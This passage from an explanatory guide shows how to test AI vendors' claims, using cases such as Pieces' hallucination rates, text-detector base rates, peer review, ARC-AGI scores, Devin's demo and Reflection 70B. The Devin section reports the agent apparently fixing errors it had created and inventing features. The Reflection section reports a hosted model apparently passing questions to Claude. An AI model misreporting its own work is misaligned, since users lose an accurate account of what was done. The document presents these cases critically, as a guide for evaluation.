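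This is expensive but possible. Pieces had generated 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, so checking one in 18 would have been enough. An earlier forecast was harder to support. When the company reached one million summaries, it quoted its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, as saying it was on track for less than one severe error per million. Even if reviewers had checked all one million summaries and found no severe errors, the upper limit on the severe error rate would have been three per million.

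Published tests of similar tools are much smaller. Stanford University (2026) reported on a pilot of a summary tool, MedAgentBrief, in which physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries. Hallucinations were rare, at 2 percent, and nobody reported severe harm. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a severe rate of up to 3 percent, which is 3,000 times the rate that Pieces advertised. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues, who called it the largest manual evaluation of AI-written clinical notes up to then. It covered 12,999 sentences, of which 1.47 percent contained hallucinations, and 44 percent of those, or about one sentence in 155 overall, were serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. The study tested different systems in experimental setups, so its error rate is weak evidence about Pieces,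 but its size shows how unusual a check of 300,000 whole summaries would be.

The rate also depends on what counts as "severe". In the Stanford pilot, one physician thought a summary was likely to cause moderate harm because it left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of antibiotics. Independent reviewers decided it posed no risk. With errors this rare, a few such decisions could change the advertised rate severalfold.

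### What Texas settled, and what Pieces answered

The Texas Attorney General's office accused Pieces of making false and misleading statements before hospitals used its products (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). The office concluded that the rates Pieces advertised were "likely inaccurate". The settlement carried no fine but required Pieces to disclose more clearly how it describes its products' performance, and to tell customers and users how the products should be used and how they could cause harm.

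Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company objected that the agreement deals only with how it reported hallucination rates and does not mention the safety of its products. It added that no industry-wide system existed for classifying these errors by severity, so it had spent several years developing its own. It also pointed out that the attorney general can end the five-year agreement after one year.

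The company has a point about the press release, since "likely inaccurate" is weaker than "false" and the attorney general did not announce a corrected rate. But its argument about classification makes the advertised number harder to trust. If there is no shared definition of a severe error, a hospital cannot compare the figure with a rival's, and it must read the company's definition to know what the figure means. In the two outlets' reports, neither side said how many summaries anyone had checked. An outsider should therefore treat the claim as unsupported but not disproved.

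### A small test can refute a large claim

Refuting such a claim can take far fewer checks than supporting it. If the severe error rate is below 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding a severe error among 1,000 randomly chosen summaries is at most about 1 percent, so a hospital that found one in such a sample would have good reason to doubt the figure.

A customer can test a text detector's accuracy claim, although EPIC argued that the average consumer has no way to test a company's AI claims. Suppose a vendor claims 98 percent accuracy and a customer runs 20 texts through the product. If the claim is true, the customer has about a 67 percent chance of seeing no errors, a 27 percent chance of one, a 5 percent chance of two and a 0.7 percent chance of three or more. A customer who sees three errors can therefore reasonably reject the claim. The table gives the chance of three or more errors for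 tools of different quality.

| True accuracy | Chance of three or more errors in 20 texts |
|---|---|
| 98 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 90 percent | 32 percent |
| 74.5 percent | 92 percent |
| 53 percent | More than 99.9 percent |

A tool that was right 53 percent of the time would almost certainly fail the test, and one that was right 74.5 percent of the time, the students' best result on non-academic text, would usually fail. The test is much worse at detecting moderate exaggeration, since a tool with 90 percent accuracy would pass two times in three. Even a tool that got all 20 texts right could have an error rate of about 14 percent. A customer can use such a test to reject a claim, but not to confirm one.

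The calculation is only valid if the test is fair, which takes some care.

The test texts have to be typical of what the vendor says the product handles, in a similar mix. Workado's model probably labeled about 96 percent of human non-academic text correctly, so a customer who tried it on 20 human-written advertisements would usually have seen no problem. Ten human texts and ten AI texts would make a better test. A tester can also show the vendor a description of the texts beforehand and ask whether the claim covers them, so that the vendor can't later object that the texts were too short.

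The tester must also know the right answers. Opinio Juris' *My Adventure in AI-Assisted “Writing” and Detection* (2026) describes one author's experiment with an article that ChatGPT wrote. Although ChatGPT had detailed instructions to write like a human, the lowest score Pangram gave to a passage of about 500 words was 75 percent AI-written. This was a fair trial, though a very small one, because the author knew where the text came from. The author then revised another section of about 700 words by hand, changing words and moving clauses. The right answer for the revised section is not obvious, so its result can't count for or against an accuracy claim unless the vendor has said how it treats edited text.

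Finally, the tester should decide before starting how many texts to run, what score counts as a flag, and how many errors will refute the claim. Someone who keeps adding texts until the third error appears will eventually reject any product that isn't perfect. An accurate claim can also fail by chance when many people test it. If 50 reporters each run 20 texts through a detector that really is 98 percent accurate, there is a 30 percent chance that at least one will see three or more errors, and that reporter is the one most likely to publish. A surprising failure is therefore worth checking on 20 new texts before anyone writes about it.

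### When the target is rare

An accurate detector can still be wrong about a large share of the texts it flags. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human texts that it leaves alone. Suppose both are 98 percent and a school runs 1,000 essays through the detector, 50 of them written by AI. The detector flags 49 of those 50. It also flags 2 percent of the 950 human essays, which is 19. Students wrote 19 of the 68 flagged essays themselves, or 28 percent.

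The number of wrong accusations depends mostly on how many honest students there are, so the proportion gets worse as cheating becomes rarer.

| AI-written essays per 1,000 | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 490 | 10 | 2 percent |
| 200 | 196 | 16 | 8 percent |
| 50 | 49 | 19 | 28 percent |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 67 percent |

Vendors often test on equal numbers of human and AI texts, as in the first row, but most classrooms are probably closer to the lower rows. A useless product can still have high accuracy. If AI wrote 5 percent of the essays, a program that labelled every essay "human" would be 95 percent accurate but would detect none of the AI essays.

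Goldman's formula gives the same result. A flag is 49 times as likely for an AI-written essay as for a human one (98 percent against 2 percent), so it multiplies the odds that the essay is AI-written by 49, from 1:19 to 49:19. The flag is strong evidence, but there is still more than a one in four chance that the student did nothing wrong.

The type of error also matters. The students' figures for their abstracts test imply that the model missed only 0.3 percent of the AI abstracts but flagged about 3.3 percent of the human ones. At those rates, if 5 percent of the texts were AI-written, 39 percent of accusations would be wrong. If the two error rates were swapped, accuracy in the students' test would still be 98.2 percent, but only about 6 percent of accusations would be wrong. A buyer who plans to accuse people based on a detector's flags needs to know its false-flag rate, which a vendor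 that has tested its product already knows.

The same arithmetic applies to alarms. EPIC cites a Flock Safety gunshot detector that had 34 percent confirmed false positives over several months of 2023, although the company claimed 90 percent accuracy. If the 34 percent is the share of alerts that were false, it does not by itself contradict the claim, because most bangs in a city are not gunshots and even an accurate detector will mistake some of them. But the share of false alerts still matters to the police officers who respond to them.

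A school cannot know in advance how many of its essays AI wrote, but it can estimate what share of a detector's accusations are wrong. It can run the detector on this year's essays and on old essays from before students had AI writing tools, all of which were written by humans. If the detector flags 4 percent of this year's essays and 2 percent of the old ones, about half of this year's accusations are wrong.

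## What does a research paper prove?

A vendor's accuracy claim is often stronger when the figure comes from a research paper than when the vendor only quotes a number, because researchers wrote the paper and others may have checked it. But Workado's borrowed figure came from competent research and still misled buyers. A paper's value to a buyer depends on what the people who checked it could see and on whether it describes the product on sale.

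### What peer review can catch

In peer review, other researchers check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. An editor usually sends the manuscript to two or three people in the same field. They consider whether the method can answer the question, whether the conclusions go beyond the results, and whether the authors have overlooked earlier work. They can ask for another experiment or a more modest conclusion, or advise the editor to reject the paper.

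Reviewers can mostly judge only what the authors chose to write down. They rarely repeat an experiment or run the software, and many never see the raw data. A careful reviewer would notice that a text detector was tested only on research abstracts, but probably not that the authors had tried five test sets and reported only the one with the best result.

Reviewers also don't check the vendor's advertising. Suppose a paper reports that a tool found 90 percent of the fractures in X-rays from one hospital. The reviewers may have insisted on the words "from one hospital", but they aren't asked to read the vendor's brochure, which leaves those words out.

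### Journals that accept almost anything

Some journals hardly check the papers they publish. Open-access journals let anyone read their articles for free and charge the authors instead. Many are rigorous, but they lose a fee whenever they reject a paper. Physics World describes "predatory" journals, which collect the fee without a proper peer-review process.

In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon tested how many open-access journals would accept an obviously bad paper. He invented a biologist, Ocorrafoo Cobange of the Wassee Institute of Medicine in Asmara, and wrote a paper about a lichen chemical that supposedly fought cancer. In *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, published in *Science*, he wrote that anyone who knew a little more than high-school chemistry and could read a simple graph should have seen that the experiments were worthless.

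He sent versions of the paper to 304 open-access publishers. According to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013), 167 came from the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), an index that is supposed to list reputable titles. Another 121 came from Jeffrey Beall's list of possible predatory publishers, and 16 were on both. By the time Science went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Another 29 seemed to be defunct, and 20 were still reviewing it.

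According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2013), a blog about academic publishing, the main criticism was that Bohannon had sent nothing to subscription journals, so his results cannot show that open-access journals are worse. His sample also leaned towards suspect publishers, since Beall had listed 137 of the 304. The 62 percent acceptance rate among journals that reached a decision therefore cannot be applied to journals in general.

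It does show how little the words "published in a peer-reviewed journal" can mean when nobody names the journal. Goldman's formula from the first section gives a rough measure. If these journals accepted every sound paper and 62 percent of worthless ones, a sound paper would be only 1.6 times as likely to be accepted as a worthless one. Acceptance would then move a reader from even odds that a paper is sound to odds of 1.6 to 1. Authors can also try again after a rejection, and a worthless paper sent to three such journals in turn would have about a 94 percent chance of getting into one of them.

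### Screening 15,000 journals

More recently, Zhuang, Liang and Acuna (2025) tried to find the bad journals themselves. *Estimating the predictability of questionable open-access journals* describes an AI system they trained on past decisions by the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ). The training data included 12,869 journals that had passed the directory's checks and 2,536 that it had removed for breaking its quality rules. According to CU Boulder (2025), Acuna's university, volunteers at the directory have flagged thousands of suspicious journals since 2003, and reputable journals tend to explain their review policies in detail on their websites.

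The researchers then ran the system on 15,191 open-access journals, and it flagged 1,437. After human experts reviewed a sample of these, the team estimated that about 345 of the flags were wrong, which leaves nearly 1,100 questionable journals. Particle.news' *AI Screens Open-Access Journals, Flags 1,000+ as Questionable in Science Advances Study*, a news summary, adds that the system probably missed about 1,782 more.

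The same arithmetic works here as for a text detector. About 76 percent of the flags were right, so a flag is a good reason for suspicion. But the system caught only 38 percent of the questionable journals, and about one in eight of the journals it did not flag was also questionable. The Scientist's *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time* gives the tool's accuracy as about 75 percent. That matches the share of flags that were right, but the share of all journals it sorted correctly would be about 86 percent.

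The screening also found patterns that a reader can look for. Questionable journals tended to publish unusually many articles, and their authors tended to list many affiliations and cite themselves often.

### Theranos and its pilot study

A paper in a genuine journal can be nearly irrelevant to what a company sells. Theranos sold blood tests that it said needed only a few drops from a finger, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. For most of the time it sold tests, the company's only published evidence was a pilot study that Holmes co-wrote, published in 2014 in the online journal Hematology Reports. The study covered six patients and tested whether frequent blood tests could give early warning of fever during chemotherapy.

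A study of six patients can be a sound pilot, so the reviewers may have done their job well. But this one could not show that the wide range of finger-prick tests Theranos offered to the public was accurate. Readers could see this from the title and the number of patients, without knowing any haematology.

In July 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Theranos's herpes test. In *FDA OKs Herpes Blood Test*, Grens quotes the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis, who welcomed the approval but still wanted peer-reviewed publications on the company's methods and results. Business Insider put the company's value at $9 billion at the time.

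Theranos published another paper in 2017, about a machine called the miniLab. The paper reported that several of the machine's tests, including one for herpes antibodies, agreed well with FDA-cleared devices. By then the company had closed its laboratories, so the paper was no evidence about the results its customers had received.

### How many AI products have a paper at all

Medical imaging is one of the few markets where researchers have counted the published evidence for each product. Software that helps doctors read scans needs a CE mark before a vendor can sell it in the European Union. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) listed 100 AI products with the mark, from 54 vendors. They searched the medical database PubMed for each product and company name, looked through the vendors' websites and asked the vendors for papers. They counted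 only studies that tested a product on data it had not been trained on.

*Artificial intelligence in radiology* found no peer-reviewed papers for 64 of the 100 products it reviewed, and a total of 237 papers for the other 36. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) published a follow-up with the same main title, covering the 173 products on the market in March 2023.

| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
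| Products | 100 | 173 |
| Products without a peer-reviewed paper | 64 percent | 34 percent |
| Products with evidence of an effect on doctors' decisions, patients or costs | 18 percent | 31 percent |
| Papers examined | 237 | 421 newer ones |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 49 percent | 45 percent |
| Papers on data collected after the study began | 19 percent | 16 percent |

The market had clearly improved, but a third of the products still had no paper. Hospitals could not fill the gap with the clinical evidence that vendors must supply to get the CE mark because, as Antonissen and colleagues point out, the public cannot see it. About a third of the products on the 2020 list were in the lowest risk class, and the vendors had certified these themselves.

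A missing paper is weaker evidence against a new product than against an old one. Most products on the 2020 list had been on sale for only about two years. Among the 85 products that appear in both counts, the share with a paper rose from 39 to 81 percent. This somewhat overstates the market's improvement, since vendors had withdrawn some of the other products. A hospital might reasonably accept "our study is under review" from a vendor in its first year but not from one in its sixth year.

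Both teams treated a paper as independent if its author list, funding statement and disclosures showed no link to the vendor. More than half of the newer papers failed that test. The share fell slightly between the two counts, although the drop is small enough to be chance. A vendor's involvement doesn't make a paper wrong, and the company that built a tool is often the first to have a reason to study it, but such a paper isn't a second opinion. On the 2023 list, 39 percent of products had only one to three papers, so the only papers a buyer finds may well be the vendor's own.

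### What the papers measure

The two studies also sorted the papers by what each one had measured, using a six-level scale that Fryback and Thornbury published in 1991 for diagnostic imaging. The table applies the scale to software that looks for strokes on brain scans.

| Level | What the paper shows | For the stroke software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool works technically | It gives the same result when it reads a scan twice |
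| 2 | The tool is accurate on its own | It finds 95 percent of strokes |
| 3 | Doctors diagnose better with it | Radiologists miss fewer strokes |
| 4 | Treatment changes | More patients get the right drug in time |
| 5 | Patients do better | Fewer patients die or lose the power of speech |
| 6 | Society benefits | The gain in health justifies the cost |

Accuracy is only the second level, and 57 percent of the newer papers measured it. About 24 percent reached level 3 or higher, about the same share as three years earlier. A vendor that advertises "saves lives" and offers an accuracy study as proof has skipped levels 3 and 4. The software could find 95 percent of strokes and save nobody, for example if radiologists already see the strokes it finds.

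Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that accuracy may be enough evidence for a tool that only takes over a measurement from a radiologist, and that demanding evidence from higher on the scale would raise its price. Antonissen and colleagues warn that their figures stop in March 2023, and name two large trials of AI in breast screening, MASAI and PRAIM, that came out later.

Vendors of hiring software or text detectors do not need an equivalent of the CE mark, and their customers, unlike hospital doctors, do not usually publish research, so published evidence for their products is probably even scarcer than for medical AI.

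### Preprints and what moderators check

A preprint is a research paper posted publicly before, or without, peer review. Most AI research first appears as a preprint, usually on arXiv, a free online archive. Anyone who looks up a vendor's "published research" will probably end up there.

Before a paper appears on the server, volunteers with expertise in the subject check that it belongs in its category and would interest professional researchers. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, the server's guide to the job, a typical day may mean screening ten papers in about ten minutes. A moderator who sees no problem does nothing, and the paper goes up. Moderators can turn down work that is unoriginal or contains falsified data, but with about a minute per paper, they will rarely discover that a plausible result is false.

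Data & Society, a research institute, describes the moderation process as closer to "career review" than to peer review. An experienced moderator can recognise at a glance an author who does not know the field, such as someone who claims to have disproved Einstein without reading the literature. This filter stops cranks but will rarely stop a startup, whose engineers usually know how to write a paper that looks right.

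The server has tightened its rules four times since the autumn of 2025, mainly because AI tools have made papers so easy to produce.

In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review (*Attention Authors*, 2025). The Decoder reported that the change does not affect ordinary research papers, the kind that vendors cite.

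Since January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. Previously, an email address at a university or research institute was enough. Ralph Wijers, who chairs the server's editorial council, said the aim was to reduce fraudulent submissions (Library Learning Space, 2026).

In mid-2026, the server made clear that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a one-year suspension. CERN Courier (2026) lists what counts as proof, including references to nonexistent papers and leftover model-generated notes with instructions to fill in the real numbers. The Next Web cites a study led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University that found a fake reference in one in 277 papers in early 2026.

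The latest rule, from October 2026, limits each author to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called it a stopgap. The server received 40,363 papers in September, about twice as many as two years before. The limit has not reduced the total so far, which was 42,000 in October according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

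The four rules govern who may post, how often, and whether a person has read the text, but none requires anyone to test a result. A small vendor with one established researcher, one paper a year and a careful proofreader can comply with all four and still publish a figure that a second test would not reproduce.

### Babylon's chatbot and the exam

In June 2018 Babylon Health, a London company that offered medical consultations through a phone app, announced that its AI had scored 81 percent on questions representative of the exam for British family doctors. The average pass mark over the previous five years had been 72 percent. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which runs the exam, replied that Babylon had probably used practice questions, which might not match the range or standard of the real ones.

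Babylon also released a preprint. In its main experiment, doctors acted as patients described in written cases, and the AI and seven other doctors tried to diagnose them. The researchers reported that the AI was about as accurate as the doctors and that its advice on how urgently to seek care was, on average, safer.

That November The Lancet published a reply by Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong. They did not need access to the software, because they could base all their objections on the preprint.

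- Doctors had entered the symptoms into the system, although its intended users were patients. A doctor who acts out chest pain knows which details matter, and a frightened patient may leave them out.
- The researchers had not tested whether the differences between the AI and the doctors could be due to chance.
- One of the seven doctors did badly, which pulled down the average that the AI had to match.
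- The three clinicians who judged the quality of the diagnoses often disagreed with one another.
- For a comparison with an earlier study, the researchers had used only 30 of its 45 cases, and the people who picked them were not blinded.

An AI can beat the average doctor in a study and still do worse than most of the doctors. For example, if six doctors score 80 percent and one scores 45, their average is 75. An AI that scores 77 could be described as beating doctors, even though six of the seven did better.

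Fraser, Coiera and Wong concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that the system could do better than doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might do significantly worse. They did not show that the system was bad, and they asked for clinical testing. Their reply came about five months after the announcement, but an investor or health official who read the preprint in June could have raised the first objection that day by asking who had typed in the symptoms.

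### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a small AI company in Singapore, posted a preprint that attracted far more attention than most. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described an AI system with 27 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Large companies' language models have far more. In a design that borrows from neuroscience, one part of the model plans slowly, another works out details quickly, and the two exchange information.

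The main result was on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives two or three examples of a grid before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it correctly to a new grid within two attempts. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 40.3 percent, against 34.5 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both much larger models.

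The team had measured its score on the benchmark's public evaluation puzzles, which anyone can download with the answers. Developers who work with public puzzles for months can end up favouring methods that happen to suit those puzzles, without intending to cheat. The remedy is to test on held-out data, which the vendor has not seen and could not have tuned the product to. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, keeps such a set.

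### The score on hidden puzzles

*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32 percent when ARC Prize ran Sapient's code on 100 hidden puzzles. This was 9 points below the claimed score, which ARC Prize rounds to 41 percent.

The drop does not look like a sign of cheating. ARC Prize had never matched the public and hidden sets for difficulty, and it considered the drop to be at the high end of normal variation. A model that had merely adapted to the public puzzles might have fallen to 10 percent or less. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since a model with a true success rate of 41 percent would solve 32 or fewer of 100 puzzles about 4 percent of the time. ARC Prize called the result impressive for such a small model.

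The comparison with the larger models held up less well than the score did. Wang and colleagues had compared their model's score on public puzzles with rivals' scores from ARC Prize's official leaderboard, where verified scores come from hidden puzzles. On hidden puzzles their model scored 32 percent, slightly below o3-mini-high's 34.5. With only 100 puzzles, that gap is too small to rank the two, but the preprint's statement that the small model "substantially surpasses" the larger ones no longer holds for o3-mini-high.

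### What produced the gains

ARC Prize then asked which part of the design was responsible for the score. Engineers answer such questions with an ablation, in which they remove or replace one component, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the result changes.

In one test, an ordinary transformer, the standard design behind most language models, replaced Sapient's two-part "hierarchical" design. The transformer was the same size and came within about 5 points of the original without any special tuning. Sapient's design used more computation, which may explain some of the difference.

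The next test varied the outer loop, which the preprint describes only briefly. In this loop, the model drafts an answer, decides whether it is finished, and if not, feeds the draft back in to improve it. One round of improvement added 13 points over none, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

Sapient trained the model on the example grids of 960 puzzles, including the 400 on which it would be scored. This was legitimate because the model never saw the answers used for scoring. But when ARC Prize trained it on those 400 puzzles alone, it still reached 31 percent, so most of the score came from learning the specific puzzles in the test. The model identifies each puzzle by a code that it learns in training, so it cannot attempt a new puzzle until its owner trains it again. This leaves it far from the "general-purpose reasoning systems" described in the preprint's summary as a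 future goal.

So the score mostly held up, but the explanation for it did not. A later paper, *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), also notes that the gains may come largely from repeated processing rather than the hierarchy. It describes a simpler successor with one small network that matches or exceeds more complex hierarchical designs.

Wang and colleagues did compare their model with an ordinary transformer, and theirs performed more than twice as well. But the new model differed from the transformer in both its hierarchy and its mechanism for deciding when to stop refining, so the result cannot show which one mattered. A reader with no coding experience can look for this problem by finding the comparison on which the paper's explanation depends and listing everything that differs between the two sides.

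### From the preprint to the press release

In July 2025 Sapient Intelligence (2025) announced the model in a press release that claimed much more than the preprint did. The company reported a score of 5 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark. ARC Prize later measured 2 percent on 120 hidden puzzles, which is two or three correct answers instead of the six expected at 5 percent. ARC Prize had matched the public and hidden sets for difficulty this time, so the scores should have been similar, but such small counts prove little either way.

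The press release also says the model raised the accuracy of weather forecasts several weeks ahead to 97 percent. It names no study, test data or rival forecast, and it doesn't explain what 97 percent accuracy would mean for a temperature or a rainfall total. The preprint's tests covered grid puzzles, sudoku and mazes, not weather forecasting. Guan Wang, the founder and chief executive, added that the model "actually thinks and reasons like a person".

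The research paper that accompanied the announcement contains the puzzle scores but not the forecasts, and no puzzle score could establish that a program thinks like a person. A reader who knew there was a paper might have assumed that it supported all of these claims. The safest way to read such a release is to mark each claim and look for it in the paper.

Corrections reach fewer people than the announcements they correct. According to ARC Prize, X posts about the preprint had drawn more than four million views. Three months after ARC Prize published its check, Fortune (2025) ran a profile recounting how the founders had watched their small prototype outperform systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

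Sapient deserves credit for publishing its code and answering ARC Prize's questions. The run on the 100 hidden puzzles cost $148.50 and took a little over nine hours. Without the code, nobody outside the company could have found out that the hierarchy contributed so little. The preprint had not been peer reviewed, but it received a more thorough examination than most reviewers give a journal article.

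### What a reader without training can check

The authors' employers usually appear under the title. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model preprint has nine authors. Seven worked at Sapient, including the first author, who is its chief executive, and the other two were at Tsinghua University. The funding statement and disclosures, usually at the end of a paper, may show that a professor with a university address also advises the company. The radiology researchers used only affiliations, funding and disclosures to decide whether a paper was independent, and anyone can do the same in a few minutes. Because the check depends on honest disclosure, it can show that a vendor was involved but cannot fully rule out involvement.

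When a vendor's own staff wrote the paper, a reader should check whether anyone else has published one on the product. Searching for the product's name on PubMed or a general search engine is a start, but it returns a lot of irrelevant material. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found 791 papers by searching PubMed, but only 175 were original studies of how well a product worked. The search missed 62 papers, about a quarter of their final total, which they found on vendors' websites or got from the vendors. A reader should also ask the vendor for a full list of papers on the product, and ask which ones it had no part in.

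Checking the journal's record takes a little longer. A reader can see whether the DOAJ lists an open-access journal, whether its website explains how it reviews papers, and how many articles it publishes. Bohannon's fake paper took no expertise to reject, so publication in a journal that accepted it, or that publishes similar work, adds no support to a vendor's claim. Finding no problems is less informative, because the 2025 screening missed many questionable journals. For a preprint, the reader can search for the title to see whether a journal or conference has since accepted the paper and whether the figures changed between versions. Acceptance by a respected conference usually means more than acceptance by an unknown journal.

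Few laypeople can run a vendor's code, but they can check whether the paper links to it, whether the test data are available, and whether outsiders have used either. A vendor that keeps its code private, or cannot publish patients' scans, can still let an outside group test the product on data the group chooses. Refusing to allow this is harder to excuse than withholding code or data.

The last check is whether the paper tested the product the vendor sells. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, a review of software that looks for lung nodules, included only studies that tested the CE-marked version or an earlier one, and excluded prototypes. A reader can apply the same rule by searching the paper for the product's name and version number. If neither appears, the vendor should be able to confirm in writing which system the researchers tested and what has changed since.

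## What does a demonstration prove?

A vendor with no published paper can still show its product working. A demonstration is often more persuasive than a written account, but it proves only that the system did the task once, on that input. It doesn't show how often the system succeeds, how it would handle a customer's inputs, or how much help it had.

The number of attempts behind a demonstration matters more than most viewers realise. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, published an unusually detailed result in September 2026. According to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), an article on a little-known AI site, Figure's robot completed 56 percent of its attempts in 30 homes it had never seen. Without the company's pretraining on videos of people, it completed 9 percent. Either version could produce a flawless video, since even the weaker one would succeed about once every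 11 attempts on average and the company could publish that success.

Goldman's formula shows that such a video is weak evidence. If Figure announced a single attempt in advance, the better robot would be about six times as likely to succeed as the weaker one. But if the company filmed up to 25 attempts and released only a success, the weaker robot would succeed at least once about 90 percent of the time, and the better one almost always. The video would then multiply a viewer's odds that this is the better robot by only 1.1.

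### Four forms of demonstration

Demonstrations differ in how much the vendor controls. The table runs from the most control to the least.

| Form | What the vendor controls | What an outsider gains |
|---|---|---|
| Edited video | The task, the number of attempts, the cuts, the speed and any helpers | Evidence that the result is possible, if the recording is honest |
| Staged live show | The task, the setting, the rehearsals and any helpers offstage | A chance to see a failure |
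| Hosted access, where the product runs on the vendor's computers | The system that answers, and any people behind it | A free choice of inputs |
| Trial on the buyer's own cases | Little, unless the product still runs on the vendor's computers | A count of successes and failures on work that matters to the buyer |

A live show is better evidence than a video because the vendor cannot edit out a failure. In December 2025 a Tesla robot collapsed at a company event in Miami named Autonomy Visualized. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the fall raised doubts about how autonomous the robots were. But the fall showed only that the robot was unreliable, not whether a person was controlling it, since a robot can fall either way.

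### Devin's freelance job

In March 2024 a startup named Cognition introduced Devin, a coding agent that plans and writes software with little supervision. One of the videos in the launch post, Wu's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (2024), showed Devin working on a job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Wu wrote that Cognition had tried giving Devin real jobs there, "and it could do those too!"

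About a month later, the host of the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs went through that video almost frame by frame. 80 Level's *First AI software engineer creators are accused of lying* covered the resulting accusation. The customer had asked for instructions for running an existing program on a cloud server, but Devin wrote code instead. The program already came with instructions, which still worked after a change to one line. Devin appeared to repair errors in the customer's files, but the customer's program did not contain those files. The host inferred that Devin had created them and was correcting its own mistakes.

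The video also made the job look quick, although the on-screen timestamps ran over many hours and into the next day. The host did the job in about half an hour. The accompanying text said viewers would see Devin get paid for its work, but the video didn't show that.

Devin's failure to do what the customer asked is a more serious objection than its slowness, since a slow agent might still be worth having if it costs less than an engineer. A viewer who knew no programming could discover that failure by comparing the customer's request with what Devin delivered.

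Outsiders had little chance to try Devin until December 2024, when Cognition opened it to general customers. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) report that their company, Answer.AI, gave it 20 tasks of its own choosing. Devin failed at 14 and succeeded at 3, and the other 3 were inconclusive.

Devin succeeded at its first two tasks. It moved data from one office program to another in about an hour, with only a few minutes of human attention, and it built a tool for tracking the positions of planets. A buyer who stopped there would have seen only successes, but Devin succeeded at just 3 of the 20 tasks. If those three successes had been randomly distributed, the chance of the first two tasks both succeeding would have been about 1 in 60. The team may have been lucky, or they may have started with tasks that suited the product, as most people do when they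 try something new.

Some of the failures would have looked like successes in a video. Devin produced a colour theme for a web page that seemed to work until a tester tried to change it and found that the colours came from the default settings. It spent more than a day on a task that turned out to be impossible, and made up features that didn't exist. One team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, then wrote it in about 90 minutes. The team found no pattern that predicted which tasks Devin would complete successfully.

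With only 20 tasks, the true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 3 to 38 percent. Answer.AI also relies on some unusual programming tools, which may have made Devin's work harder. But a second small trial had similar results. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024), an engineer's blog post, reports one full success and one partial success in 10 tasks, at a cost of $212.

The benchmark score in Cognition's launch post was a better guide to Devin's performance than the videos were. Wu reported that Devin had solved 13.86 percent of the problems it attempted on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs and requests from open-source software projects. The best earlier system managed 4.8 percent, even when told which files to edit. Devin was a real advance, but it still failed about six times in seven. Answer.AI's 15 percent success rate is close to Cognition's figure, though the tasks were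 different and the match may be a coincidence.

Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the trials show how a demonstration misled people in 2024, not what agents can do now. By April 2025 the engineer who had been disappointed in December thought Devin was worth $500 a month, though still weak on complex work. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (tuliren, 2025) compares it to having three to five interns. In a talk that year, Wu estimated that the length of coding tasks agents can handle was doubling every seventy days (summarised in AI Engineer, 2025). Disappointing trials go out of date as quickly as impressive demonstrations, so a buyer needs to know when either took place as well as what it showed.

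### Reflection 70B and the model behind the service

With hosted access, outsiders choose the inputs instead of the vendor, but they still can't see which system is answering. The system's identity became the main dispute over Reflection 70B, a language model announced in September 2024 by Matt Shumer, who ran the startup OthersideAI.

Shumer adapted Meta's free Llama 3.1 70B model and called the result the best open-source model in the world. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) describes the method, "reflection tuning", which trains a model to look for mistakes in its first answer and correct them. In one example, the model counted two r's in "strawberry", then corrected its answer to three. Shumer had trained the model on examples like this, so the demonstration showed little about how well it would answer unfamiliar questions.

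Shumer published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone could download and test it. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that it did worse than the Llama model it was based on. Shumer replied that the upload had mistakenly mixed several models together and that the version on his company's own servers did better.

Shumer then gave selected people private access to a hosted version. Artificial Analysis repeated its tests and got better scores, but it couldn't confirm which model it had tested. When new weights appeared for download, they did significantly worse than the hosted version. Users also found signs that the hosted service was sometimes passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five days after the launch, according to IBM, Shumer posted, "I got ahead of myself."

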